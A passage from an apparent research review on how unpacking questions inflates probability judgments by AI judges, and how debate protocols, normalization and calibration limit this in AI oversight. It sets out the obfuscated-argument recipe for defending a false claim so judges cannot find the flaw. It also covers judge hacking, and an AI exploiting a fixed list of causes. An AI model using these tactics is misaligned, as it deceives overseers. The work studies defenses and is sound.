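The benefit was smaller in legal work. Akinwande and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full contract along with each legal document and compared its verdicts with those of expert lawyers. Judging the criteria in groups of four gave a kappa of 0.655, compared with 0.612 for a single call and 0.628 for a single call with extra computation. In assessments of 187 clinical trials, each with 22 questions about possible bias, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 0.34 to 0.42 when it answered one question per call. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 didn't improve, apparently because they could handle all 22 questions in one call.

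Three other tests showed no benefit from splitting either:

- A single judge could check as many as 64 software patches together without becoming less accurate, because it could assess each patch by reading it directly.
- Individually easy fact checks showed no decline as their number grew.
- On artificial arithmetic problems, extra computation solved the problem without any division.

Dividing a long list of criteria among calls also differs from breaking up a single criterion. When Akinwande and colleagues split difficult criteria into smaller checks, agreement clearly improved for a mid-sized judge on one dataset but fell in most other combinations of dataset and judge. For an overseer, this supports dividing an existing rubric among calls more than making the rubric finer.

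A judge can also give an overall score alongside its scores for separate attributes. *What makes the whole?* (Bhat and Varma, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examined whether model judges build the overall score from the attribute scores. It tested four models on summaries, dialogues and essays, with attributes such as coherence or relevance. A formula based on the attribute scores explained 76% to 93% of the variation in the overall scores, which would suggest that the models combine the parts much as an overseer would.

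However, the attributes that mattered most in these formulas were largely unrelated to those that mattered most to people. Bhat and Varma also damaged one trait of a text at a time, and found that a good fit between the scores didn't mean the judge responded properly to the damage. A judge might form a general impression of an essay and give every attribute a similar score. The overall score would then match the parts almost perfectly, even though the judge never assessed them separately. The structure of the rubric explained 17 times as much of the variation in how scores combined as the choice of model did. An overseer therefore can't take agreement between an overall grade and a weighted sum of attribute scores as proof that either is sound.

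### Which tests could reveal inflation

Unpacking could inflate either the sum of a model's separate answers (explicit subadditivity) or a single answer (implicit subadditivity).

Zhu and Griffiths used equations that can detect an inflated sum, and found one in the older models they tested. Imannezhad and colleagues used four-way totals, which can also detect inflation. GPT-5's totals were almost perfect, but it could see its earlier answers, so this result is less informative than one from separate conversations. Potash used separate conversations, but mostly with two-way splits. So there is some evidence that newer models' sums are less inflated than people's, but little evidence about how models judge many unlikely branches separately.

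Joy's design cannot reveal an inflated total, because both systems' probabilities are forced to sum to 100% within each question. It could detect partition dependence where categories contain different numbers of labels. In TREC, for example, 13 of the 50 specific labels belong to the category "numeric". Splitting probability equally among the labels in the direct question would give that category 26%, while splitting it equally among the six categories would give it 17%. In CLINC150, every category has 15 labels, so an equal split gives each category 10% in either format, and a constant pull towards equal shares can't explain the large disagreements on that dataset.

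The designs of the next four studies can't isolate unpacking inflation. The subgroup estimates of Wolf and colleagues are weighted averages, which don't grow just because there are more groups. Bosse and colleagues gave the model new information along with the subquestions, and many of the subquestions were clues to the main event, not parts of it. Akinwande and colleagues listed the same criteria in both conditions and changed only how many the judge handled at once. Bhat and Varma compared scores, which don't have to add up to a fixed total.

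No study described here tested whether a single answer rises when the question names the parts. The experiment on past software changes suggested earlier for human judges would be simple to run with models, because they could answer the packed and unpacked questions in separate conversations. In the payment example, naming the causes raised the support for an outage from 1 to 1.5, an increase of ln(1.5), or 0.41, in log-odds. If the difference between the two answers varied across changes with a standard deviation of 0.6, about 20 past changes would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.41, and about 280 would be enough for an effect of 0.1. Potash's 1,590 prompts cost about $4 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $18 for Claude Opus 5.5, so cost is not an obstacle. Researchers would need several wordings of each question, because rewording alone changes models' answers. If they also wanted to add up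 separate answers, they would need at least three causes with small probabilities.

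## Debate rules that reward accurate probabilities for subclaims

Averages, products and thresholds use a judge's estimates unchanged, so if a model gives 10% for an outage and 20% when it considers the causes separately, these rules don't correct the gap. Some debate protocols try to remove it through training. An AI system supplies the probabilities, and it loses reward when an opponent can predict how its answers about the parts will differ from its answer about the whole. If the training succeeds, the fourth premise of the argument for concern, that the combining rule does not remove the increase, is at least partly false for these protocols. However, the protocols were designed to solve a different problem, which shaped their rules.

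### Flaws that neither side can find

Recursive debate exposes a false claim only if the opponent can tell which of its subclaims to attack. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often split a false claim so that neither side can find the faulty subclaim. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose someone has multiplied two secret primes of 300 digits each, and a dishonest debater claims the product is prime. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of the product into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these ten subclaims are true. To find the false one, the opponent would have to factor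 the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If the opponent picks an interval at random, the dishonest debater splits it into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the interval containing the factor every time is one in a million.

Even an unbiased judge can go wrong here. A well-calibrated judge who can't factor the number would give each interval, seen alone, a 90% chance of containing no factor. A weakest-link rule with a threshold of 85% would accept the claim, and the product rule would give it a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The correct probability is zero because exactly one interval contains a factor, which separate estimates for the ten intervals cannot reflect.

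Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could point out that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about debates they had run between people on physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. The honest arguments there were also long, with around 30 claims before even half of the argument had been written out. On claims simple enough for the judge, the largest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. If the wording of a question shifted the judge's probability by a few percentage points, that would be enough to reverse the verdict.

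They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim, such as "this release is safe". The debater picks a statement that is about 50% likely to be true, such as "the library rounds payments down", then claims both that the library rounds down and that if it does, the release is safe. In formal logic exactly one of these claims is false, but someone who doesn't know how the library rounds can't tell which. Splitting each claim again in a similar way doubles the number of claims and still leaves only one false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it correct.

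### A bet against the estimator

If the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of error, the rules have to reward accurate probabilities. Choosing the better of two answers doesn't do this. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. The second debater's answer looks better 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily. With a logarithmic score, the average penalty is about 0.10 for answering 98% and 0.18 for 99.99%.

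Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in July 2026, gives the job of estimating to one of the two AI systems. The prover makes the argument, and the estimator assigns the probabilities. In the payment example, suppose the release is an old one, so that there is an answer to find. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The prover states whether the release caused an outage, and the estimator gives a probability of 10% that it did. The prover gets a small initial reward if its answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
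2. The prover calls the 10% too low, about right or too high. It also splits the claim into subclaims, here the four possible causes.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false answers. It might give 5% to each cause acting alone and 80% to none of them.
4. A random draw selects one combination according to these probabilities. A rule that both sides accepted in advance turns the combination into an outcome for the main claim, which is 1 for an outage and 0 for no outage.
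5. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue, such as the memory leak. The estimator's 5% for it becomes the earlier probability in the next round, where the prover again calls it too low, about right or too high.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true.

In each round before the last, the prover receives

weight × direction × (recomposed outcome − earlier probability),

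where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the last round, the human judge's answer takes the place of the recomposed outcome.

Suppose the prover claims that the 10% estimate is too low. The draw produces an outage 20% of the time, and the prover then earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 before weighting. The other 80% of the time, the prover loses 0.10. The prover's average gain is 0.2 × 0.90 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.10, which equals the gap between the recomposed and direct estimates. It is as if the estimator had sold a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if there is an outage, then bought it back for 20 cents.

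The rule therefore penalises subadditivity between one level of the debate and the next. If the estimator consistently gives a higher total probability to the listed causes than to "an outage", the prover can gain by answering "too low". The prover can also exploit a bias towards equal shares. In the earlier example where eight separate yes-or-no questions raised the total to 45%, the prover would gain 0.35 per round on average. Adding branches to influence the verdict thus exposes the estimator's bias, which training should then reduce.

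The estimator loses nothing on average from random inconsistency, because the prover has to choose a direction before seeing the estimates for the subclaims. In *Latent Coherence*, models' direct estimates were sometimes above and sometimes below their recomposed ones. A prover could gain from models like these only by learning which kinds of claim produce which error.

The joint distribution also handles the prime-number trick. The estimator can coherently assign zero probability to the number being prime and a 10% chance to each of the ten intervals being the only one with a factor. If the prover picks an interval and claims that the estimator's 90% probability of no factor there is too low, the prover gains 0.10 nine times in ten and loses 0.90 the tenth time. The average is zero, so the estimator avoids an expected loss without finding the factor.

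### What the human judge adds

If an estimator's direct estimate is 10% but its estimates for the separate causes add up to 20%, it can remove the gap by lowering each cause's estimate to 2.5% or by raising the direct estimate to 20%. It might get the lower figures just by dividing its direct estimate among the causes. Only the human judgments in the last round give it a reason to choose one solution over the other.

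Suppose that each of four causes, such as memory leaks, led to an outage in 2.5% of many similar releases, and that human judges identify these cases correctly. An estimator that gives 5% for one cause will lose 0.025 on average to a prover who calls this too high, so training pushes it towards 2.5% for each cause and 10% for the whole. But if judges who consider one cause at a time blame it too often, in 5% of cases, then giving 5% avoids a loss. The estimator will learn to give 20% for the four causes together. Because its estimates must be coherent, it will also learn to give 20% when asked about an outage directly, so the gap closes only because the direct estimate rises to the inflated total.

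Human judges may be too inconsistent for any estimator to match. Charlie Steiner raised this problem in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the inventors' less technical account. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so it can steer the debate towards questions on which people are biased. Suppose judges say yes to 10% of outage claims when they consider the whole, but to 5% for each of four causes, which add up to 20%. The prover can split the claim and call an estimate of 10% too low, or leave it whole and call an estimate of 20% too high. An estimate of 15% is off by 5 points either way.

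Irving replied that he agreed systematic human bias is a big issue. He separated the question of whether the answer would be safe if people checked every branch of the argument from the question of whether the debate gives the same answer with less work. Prover-estimator debate addresses only the second. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), likewise lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. UK AISI's research agenda includes an open problem on whether the estimator could block questions that exploit human bias.

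*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests a partial remedy. If human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, the debater attacking an argument could be allowed to overrule them on that fraction. The argument would then succeed only if it survived any errors of that size. But the fraction depends on which questions are counted. Judges may be wrong about only 1% of ordinary software questions, while a trained prover ends nearly every debate on a question they get wrong. The remedy also suits rare errors better than common ones such as subadditivity, which most of Hill's search planners showed.

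### How far small errors can spread

Even a good estimator will make small errors, and some arguments enlarge them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split into subclaims ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A low ρ means a stable argument.

One of their examples is a claim that counts as true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. If 40 of 60 studies support the claim, critical flaws in 10 of those 40 would be enough to remove the majority. If a random 10 always failed together, each supporting study would have a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion would change every time. The conclusion would then be four times as likely to change as each study is to be wrong. No other pattern of errors makes a change more likely at the same error rate, so ρ is 4. If each study has only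 a 3% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 12% chance of changing.

When q steps must all hold, ρ is q, because a single error breaks the chain. With ten steps and an ε of 0.03, the probability that the conclusion changes can be as high as 0.30. It reaches 0.30 if no two steps fail together, and would be about 0.26 if failures were independent. ρ is also high for a bare majority. If only 50 of 99 studies support a claim, ρ is 50, because an error in any one of the 50 could reverse the conclusion. With two-thirds of studies in favour, ρ stays at 4 when the number of studies doubles, unlike in a chain, where ρ grows with length.

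The rewards grow from round to round for the sake of stability. Suppose a release is safe because ten steps all hold, but the estimator gives it only a 70% chance of being safe. When the prover lists the steps, the estimator gives each one 97% and assumes that no two would fail together. The ten doubts of 3% add up to the original 30%, so the estimates are coherent, and the estimator loses nothing on average by giving them. The prover then picks a step, and the human judge confirms it. The estimator loses only 0.03, although its first answer was off by 0.30. To compensate, each round has ρ times the weight of the one before. With a ρ of 10, an error of 0.03 in the last round is penalized as much as an error of 0.30 in the previous round, so the estimator gains nothing by spreading a large error over many subclaims.

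The July 2026 revision also corrects a mistake in the main theorem. The earlier definition of stability limited the errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others. The new definition limits the errors in each subclaim's overall, or marginal, probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the paper later, found and fixed the mistake.

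The two definitions differ most when errors occur together. If each of the 40 supporting studies independently had a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least ten errors would be less than one in a million. But a 3% marginal probability is also compatible with a 12% chance that ten studies fail at once, for instance because they used the same faulty dataset. The corrected definition covers this case, which makes the majority argument look much less secure.

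### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first, completeness, is that an honest prover can earn at least a certain average reward against any estimator, however powerful, if it knows the correct answer to every subclaim and has a stable way to split the claim. The second, soundness, is that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 80% of the time can therefore expect at most about 80% of the honest prover's guaranteed reward against that estimator.

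Soundness doesn't require stability, because the estimator can still answer a dishonest prover's fragile argument with doubts that the prover cannot exploit. But the protocol also rejects honest provers whose only arguments are fragile. In a comment on the 2025 version, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it did not solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both. She also noted that its stability condition excluded any proof in which every step must be correct. The revised version allows such proofs if ρ is as large as the number of steps, but making ρ that large has a serious drawback.

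The drawback is that the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks with each round of splitting. With d rounds, it is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, on a scale where the last round has a weight of 1. For two rounds, this is about 0.016 when ρ is 4, and 0.001 for chains of ten steps, where ρ is 10. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, which is 16 in the first case and 100 in the second. With five rounds, ρᵈ is about 1,000 and 100,000, respectively.

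The estimator also needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows as 2^(3q) when the prover lists q subclaims at a time. That contributes a factor of 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. A long list would have to be split into several short ones, which adds rounds.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one by repeatedly correcting any difference from the truth that the prover could detect. This procedure needs the true answers, and training would have to find a good estimator without them. The prover and estimator also need access to the same knowledge, as Irving explained in the comments. This could be the case, for example, if they are copies of one model and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning. If the AI system that wrote the payment software has hidden a fault that the estimator cannot detect, the guarantee no longer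 applies.

A stable argument usually needs many independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that a human judge may be unable to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent. A judge would face the same difficulty with the ten research papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagine.

### A later protocol without probability estimates

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of arguments without asking debaters for probabilities. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second debater calculates ρ from the agreed rule and these answers. If ρ is above a set limit, the first debater loses for making a fragile argument. Otherwise, the second debater selects a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judge settles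 the last one.

Suppose the first debater falsely claims that most of the 60 studies support a conclusion, and says that 40 do. At most 30 do, so at least 10 of those 40 answers are false, and picking one of the 40 at random exposes a false answer at least 25% of the time. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ at each level and 1/ρᵈ over d levels. With two levels and a ρ of 4, the chance is at least one in 16, so 47 repetitions are enough to catch a false claim with 95% probability. Two levels of ten-step chains require 299 repetitions.

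The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. The second debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking questions can use far fewer human answers. They mention a July 2026 approach by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that needs only one AI system but requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance.

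Nobody adds up the estimates for the branches in this protocol, so there is no combined estimate to inflate. The human judge's mistakes still matter, because the theory treats the judge's answers as correct. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 3% of true subclaims, independently each time. An honest debater would then have a 76% chance of losing at least once in 47 repetitions. The overseer could tolerate a few losses, but would need many more repetitions to distinguish an honest debater who loses 3% of the time from a dishonest one who loses 6%. If naming possible faults makes judges reject more true subclaims, telling the two apart becomes even harder.

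### Training models to play the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used three of Meta's small Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge. The estimator trained after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, which follows the theory's requirement that the estimator adapt to the prover.

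Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. The estimator's squared error fluctuated throughout training, and the smallest model's accuracy stayed around 60%. The smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the larger provers' average rewards stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned everything a probability of about 50% even though it could read the passage.

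Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that there is a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what this kind of training can achieve, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The prover hardly changed during training, so it never learned to exploit the estimator's errors. They list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. They also didn't test deliberately obfuscated arguments.

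The experiment provides even less evidence about subadditivity, because the estimator was trained to minimise its squared error against the stand-in judge's answers to individual subclaims, not on the game's own reward. This training did not directly penalise the estimator when its estimate for a claim differed from the one recomposed from its subclaims. For example, an estimator that gives 50% to a claim and 50% to each of three independent steps that must all hold has a recomposed estimate of 12.5%. Under the game's reward, the penalty for that gap would have been 0.375, before weighting, if the prover had answered "too high". Scoring every subclaim separately also requires a judge who can answer all of them, and debate is meant for cases where no such judge exists.

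No other published experiment appears to have trained models on this protocol. Related methods have had some success. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 system for mathematical proofs in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a progress update from July 2026, reports in its title a gain in proposal accuracy and also "judge hacking", which means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

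To test whether the game reduces subadditivity, researchers would have to train an estimator on the consistency reward and then ask it about new claims whose outcomes they know. They would ask for the direct estimate and the estimates for the parts in separate conversations. If the direct estimate agreed with the combined estimate from the parts but both were too high, the human answers used in training would be the likely cause.

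## Ways to ask and combine that limit the distortion

An overseer who can't train a model on debate rewards can still choose what to ask a judge and how to combine the answers. If those choices remove the increase in judged probability that comes from listing parts, the fourth premise of the argument for concern is false. Most available remedies reduce one kind of distortion but leave others in place.

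### Making the estimates sum to 100%

Suppose an outage has already happened, and the overseer asks a judge about each of the four possible causes separately. The judge gives 45% to a database fault, 35% to a memory leak, 30% to a clash with the partner bank's software and 20% to anything else. Exactly one cause started the outage, so the answers should total 100%, but they total 130%. Normalization divides each answer by the total, which gives 34.6%, 26.9%, 23.1% and 15.4%.

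In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested corrections of this kind on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained person belonged to each of four tribes, using figures from which the correct answers could be calculated. Each analyst's four estimates totalled 154% on average in one group and 177% in the other. Normalization would have reduced the analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 13.

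Much of this gain requires no insight from the judge. A similar correction reduced the analysts' error to 15 points, but it also reduced the error of randomly generated numbers from 33 points to 21. Normalization doesn't change how a judge ranks the possibilities, and the analysts' rankings were only weakly related to the correct ranking.

The overseer of a language model may not have a complete list of possible answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) addresses this by having the model generate alternative answers and state its confidence in each one separately. A model with no information about a person might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Dividing each figure by the 120% total lowers both to 50%, and adding more alternatives would lower them further. On 1,000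 trivia questions, one small model's total confidence across the answers was higher on average when its original answer was wrong.

The full method averages the normalized figure with a measure of how consistently the model answers when asked repeatedly. On three datasets, its gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.5 to 9.2 percentage points smaller than that of the best alternative. Some of this improvement may come from the consistency measure rather than from normalization.

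Two rival answers that mean the same thing would count twice, so a second model checks for overlap and the method gives them less weight. If the total is below 100%, the method leaves the original confidence unchanged, because the correct answer may be missing from the list.

Without the second safeguard, normalization divides all the probability among the listed answers, even if the list is incomplete. If the overseer forgets to include "anything else" in the outage example, the other three estimates total 110% and become 41%, 32% and 27%. These figures are coherent, but they leave no probability for any other cause. Normalization also doesn't remove partition dependence, which can occur even when a judge's answers already sum to 100%, as in the earlier example about database faults.

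Normalization helps less when the question is whether an outage will happen at all. In the original payment example, the judge gave 5% to each of four causes and 90% to no outage, a total of 110%. Normalization divides each answer by 1.1, which lowers the risk of an outage only from 20% to 18%. Mandel and colleagues' main correction replaces the judge's answers with the closest coherent set, measured by the sum of the squared changes. Here it subtracts 2 points from each of the five answers, which leaves 3% for each cause and a total risk of 12%. The company blocks releases with an outage risk above 15%, so it would block this one after normalization and allow it after the other correction. Both results obey the laws of probability, so coherence alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

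Another option is to get all the estimates in one response, so the judge can make them consistent. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), four model configurations rated a conjunction 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to one of its parts, when they judged the statements separately instead of together. For questions with three exhaustive options, answering together and then normalizing reduced one measure of error, but Jhang could not confirm a gain in accuracy. The earlier test with Stanford doctors also shows the limits of this approach, since their answers had to total 100% and still depended on which diagnoses the list named.

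### Splitting both sides

As the debate example showed, a list of ways to succeed cancels the effect of a list of ways to fail only if both lists raise support for their side by the same factor. Giving each side the same number of lines does not guarantee this. Suppose the parts of "no outage" would have a combined support of 10 if the judge considered them all. If the judge gives "no outage" only 60% of that support when treating it as a single possibility, naming the parts raises the support from 6 to 10, a factor of 1.67. If the judge gives it 90%, naming them raises the support by a factor of only 1.11. Brenner and Koehler found that this percentage seems to depend on both the particular part and the group it belongs to. A list of things the judge already had in mind will do less to offset the other side's list than a list of neglected ones.

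*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) presents a model in which the support for a branch is pᵏ, where p is the judge's underlying belief and k measures how closely the answers follow it. The judge reports the belief accurately when k is 1 and gives every branch an equal share when k is 0. Splitting an event into m equally likely parts multiplies its support by m¹⁻ᵏ. With a k of 0.69, which fits one set of experimental data best overall, splitting an event into four such parts multiplies its support by 1.54. If the overseer splits both sides into four equally likely parts, the effects cancel.

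But this only restores the answer the judge would have given without any lists, which may also be distorted. With the same k, a judge who believes there is a 10% chance of an outage will report 18% when the question has just two branches. Splitting both sides into four leaves the answer at 18%. The answer would match the judge's belief if "an outage" stayed on one line and "no outage" were split into nine equally likely ones, because an equal share for each of the ten lines would give an outage 10%. The overseer would already need to know the probability to write such a list.

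Symmetric lists therefore work best when an interested party might otherwise unpack only one side. They also work better for a single overall estimate, as in the debate example, than for a sum of separate estimates.

### Fixing the list or changing it

The overseer can also write the list of causes before anyone submits work for review. The judge would then consider the same causes in the same order for every software release. An AI system could no longer choose causes that favour it, and the judge would have no reason to take the mention of a memory leak as a hint about that release. A fixed list also makes new estimates easier to compare with old ones.

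A disadvantage of a fixed list is that unusual dangers all fall under "any other cause". In the fault-tree experiments, both students and mechanics gave that branch far too little weight. An AI system that knows the list could also take its biggest risks in ways the list doesn't name. The overseer could let reviewers propose additions, but would then need to guard against the selective unpacking that the fixed list was meant to prevent.

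Using several lists for the same case reveals how much the list matters. In the database example, the judge gave 14.5% when database faults took up one of four lines, and 19% when they took up two of five. The equal share rose by 15 points, from 25% to 40%, and the estimate rose by 4.5. If nothing else changed, the weight on equal shares must be 4.5/15, or 0.3. The overseer can then remove its contribution from the first answer:

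(14.5% − 0.3 × 25%) / 0.7 = 10%.

This is the probability that the evidence alone suggested to the judge. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a related model to develop a simple method for reducing partition dependence and reports preliminary evidence that the method works.

Suleymanov shows how to recover a judge's beliefs from the answers to yes-or-no questions about each branch. The method assumes that k is the same for all the questions and finds the value at which the recovered beliefs sum to 100%. For the four answers that totalled 130%, k is about 0.63, and the recovered beliefs are 42% for the database fault and 27%, 21% and 10% for the other branches. Normalization gave the database fault only 35% because it preserves the ratios between the answers, whereas Suleymanov's method assumes that the answers understate the differences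 between the branches.

Suleymanov tested the model on existing data from 308 Berkeley students, who had estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. The beliefs recovered from yes-or-no questions were close to the true probabilities, though the students overestimated the chance of exactly five heads and of extreme results. But the correction did not transfer well to other ways of dividing the outcomes. The best value of k was 0.82 when students judged all 11 outcomes, 2.17 with five groups and 0.05 with three. With three groups (fewer than five heads, exactly five, and more than five), students gave each about a third, although exactly five heads has only a 25% probability. With five groups, they exaggerated the differences between the groups' probabilities.

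An overseer who estimates the strength of the bias with one list should not assume that the bias will be equally strong with another. It is safer to use several lists as a test. If a release passes with one reasonable list and fails with another, the judge's estimate isn't precise enough to support either decision. Choosing judges who know the subject also helps, but Fox and Clemen found that even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible to partition dependence.

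### Asking for frequencies

The overseer can ask, "Of 100 releases like this one, how many would cause an outage?" instead of asking for the probability of an outage. According to *Support Theory*, subadditivity is weaker in judgments of frequency than in judgments of probability. This may be because counting cases makes it easier to see each cause as a share of a fixed total.

Asking about frequencies weakens the distortion but does not always remove it. The fault-tree experiments and Tversky and Koehler's telephone-number check both used frequency questions and still produced distorted answers. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, likewise argue that frequency judgments are subject to large and systematic biases.

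The wording also requires the judge to imagine a group of similar cases. The company may have hundreds for a routine change to a payment system, but for the first release written entirely by a new AI system, the judge has to decide what "like this one" means. A reviewer and an AI system with different interests could each suggest a group that helps them. None of the model studies described earlier compared the two wordings in a test of unpacking, so the benefit for language models is unknown.

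### Giving more weight to consistent judges

When several judges assess the same case, the overseer can give more weight to those whose judgments are more coherent. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked forecasters additional related questions, adjusted their answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to forecasters whose answers had needed less adjustment. The combined forecasts were up to 30% better than a simple average.

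Mandel and colleagues used the formula

weight = e^(−5d),

where d is the distance between a judge's answers and the nearest coherent set. If a judge gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four exclusive causes, the nearest coherent answers are 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, here 0.10, so the judge's weight is 0.61. A judge who answers 50% to all four questions, perhaps to express ignorance, gets a weight of only 0.08.

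In their experiment, this weighting did slightly worse than a simple average of the corrected answers. The simple average reduced the error from 23 points for the original answers to 9, and most of the gain from averaging came from combining a few analysts. Mandel and colleagues suggest that weighting helped in the 2013 research because many of the questions tested general knowledge, and people with coherent answers may have known more. Their own analysts had all received the necessary information. Judges in oversight may be in either position, depending on whether they all see the same file or have to rely on what they know about the software.

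A judge can also easily give coherent probabilities without knowing the subject. A judge who gives 25% to each of four causes receives full weight, even if the evidence clearly points to one of them. If the judges are copies of the same language model, they may share an error and express it consistently, in which case neither weighting nor averaging will remove it.

Giving judges a structured procedure doesn't necessarily reduce the distortion either. Half of the analysts had learned a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they fill in a table showing how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. They were much better than the others at recognising which evidence was useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate. Their four estimates totalled 177%, versus 154% for the others, although this difference could be chance. The result shows that examining evidence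 piece by piece can improve the assessment of the pieces without improving the conclusion. It may not apply to other structured methods, because this technique counts only evidence against a hypothesis.

### Using the gap as a warning

An overseer can ask for both the direct and the recomposed estimate, in separate conversations, and check whether they agree, instead of choosing one in advance. In *Latent Coherence*, a larger gap between the two went with a larger error in the direct answer for all seven models, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 in log-odds as when the gap was at most 0.1.

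This relationship is partly arithmetic. In the payment example, the estimates of 10% and 20% differ by 0.81 in log-odds, so at least one of them must be wrong by 0.4 or more. If the true risk is about 14%, both are wrong by that much, and at any other true risk, one of them is further off. The gap therefore gives a minimum for the combined error even when no one knows the true risk.

A large gap between the direct and recomposed estimates doesn't show which one is wrong. It was usually the direct estimate for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the recomposed one for Claude Haiku 5.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro's recomposed estimates were also worse when the gap was large, mainly because it misjudged how likely each branch was, rather than what would follow from it.

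When the gap is large, it is sensible for the overseer to gather more evidence or send the case to a person. How much work this creates depends on the model. The gap exceeded 0.5 in 32 of 130 comparisons for Haiku but in only 2 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The overseer could first reword the questions and ask them again, since for some models much of the gap came from unstable answers.

A small gap is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Even when the two estimates nearly agreed, the models' direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of that error came from test items that described probabilities in words such as "usually", which a model can reasonably interpret in more than one way. The gap would also become less informative if training rewarded the model for making its estimates agree, because the model could raise its direct estimate to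 match an inflated total, as in prover-estimator debate.

### Checking estimates against known outcomes

The most direct remedy is to compare a judge's recomposed estimates with known outcomes. The company would have the judge assess old software changes whose outcomes it knows, using the current list of causes, and combine the answers in the usual way. If 100 of these changes received recomposed estimates of about 20% and 12 of them had caused an outage, the company could treat a new estimate of 20% as a risk of about 12%.

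This corrects the average error whatever its cause, and the records determine which way to adjust. Mandel and colleagues cite research in which intelligence analysts' forecasts were too cautious, and moving them closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the bias. An overseer who assumed that analysts always exaggerate would have made those forecasts worse.

With 12 outages in a hundred cases, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, which includes the 15% at which the company blocks a release. For rare disasters, the records may contain no examples. The correction also applies only to the judge, list and combining rule it was based on, because a different list can change the size and even the direction of the bias. And it can't fix errors that vary from case to case. If half the estimates of 20% should be 2% and the other half 22%, replacing them all with 12% makes the average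 right but misjudges every release.

The records may be unrepresentative too. The company knows what happened to the releases it allowed, but not whether the ones it blocked would have failed. A language model may have read about a well-known outage during training, which would make its estimates look better on old cases than on new ones. The company could create new test cases by planting faults in working software, but those faults may be easier to find than the ones an AI system would introduce by accident or on purpose.

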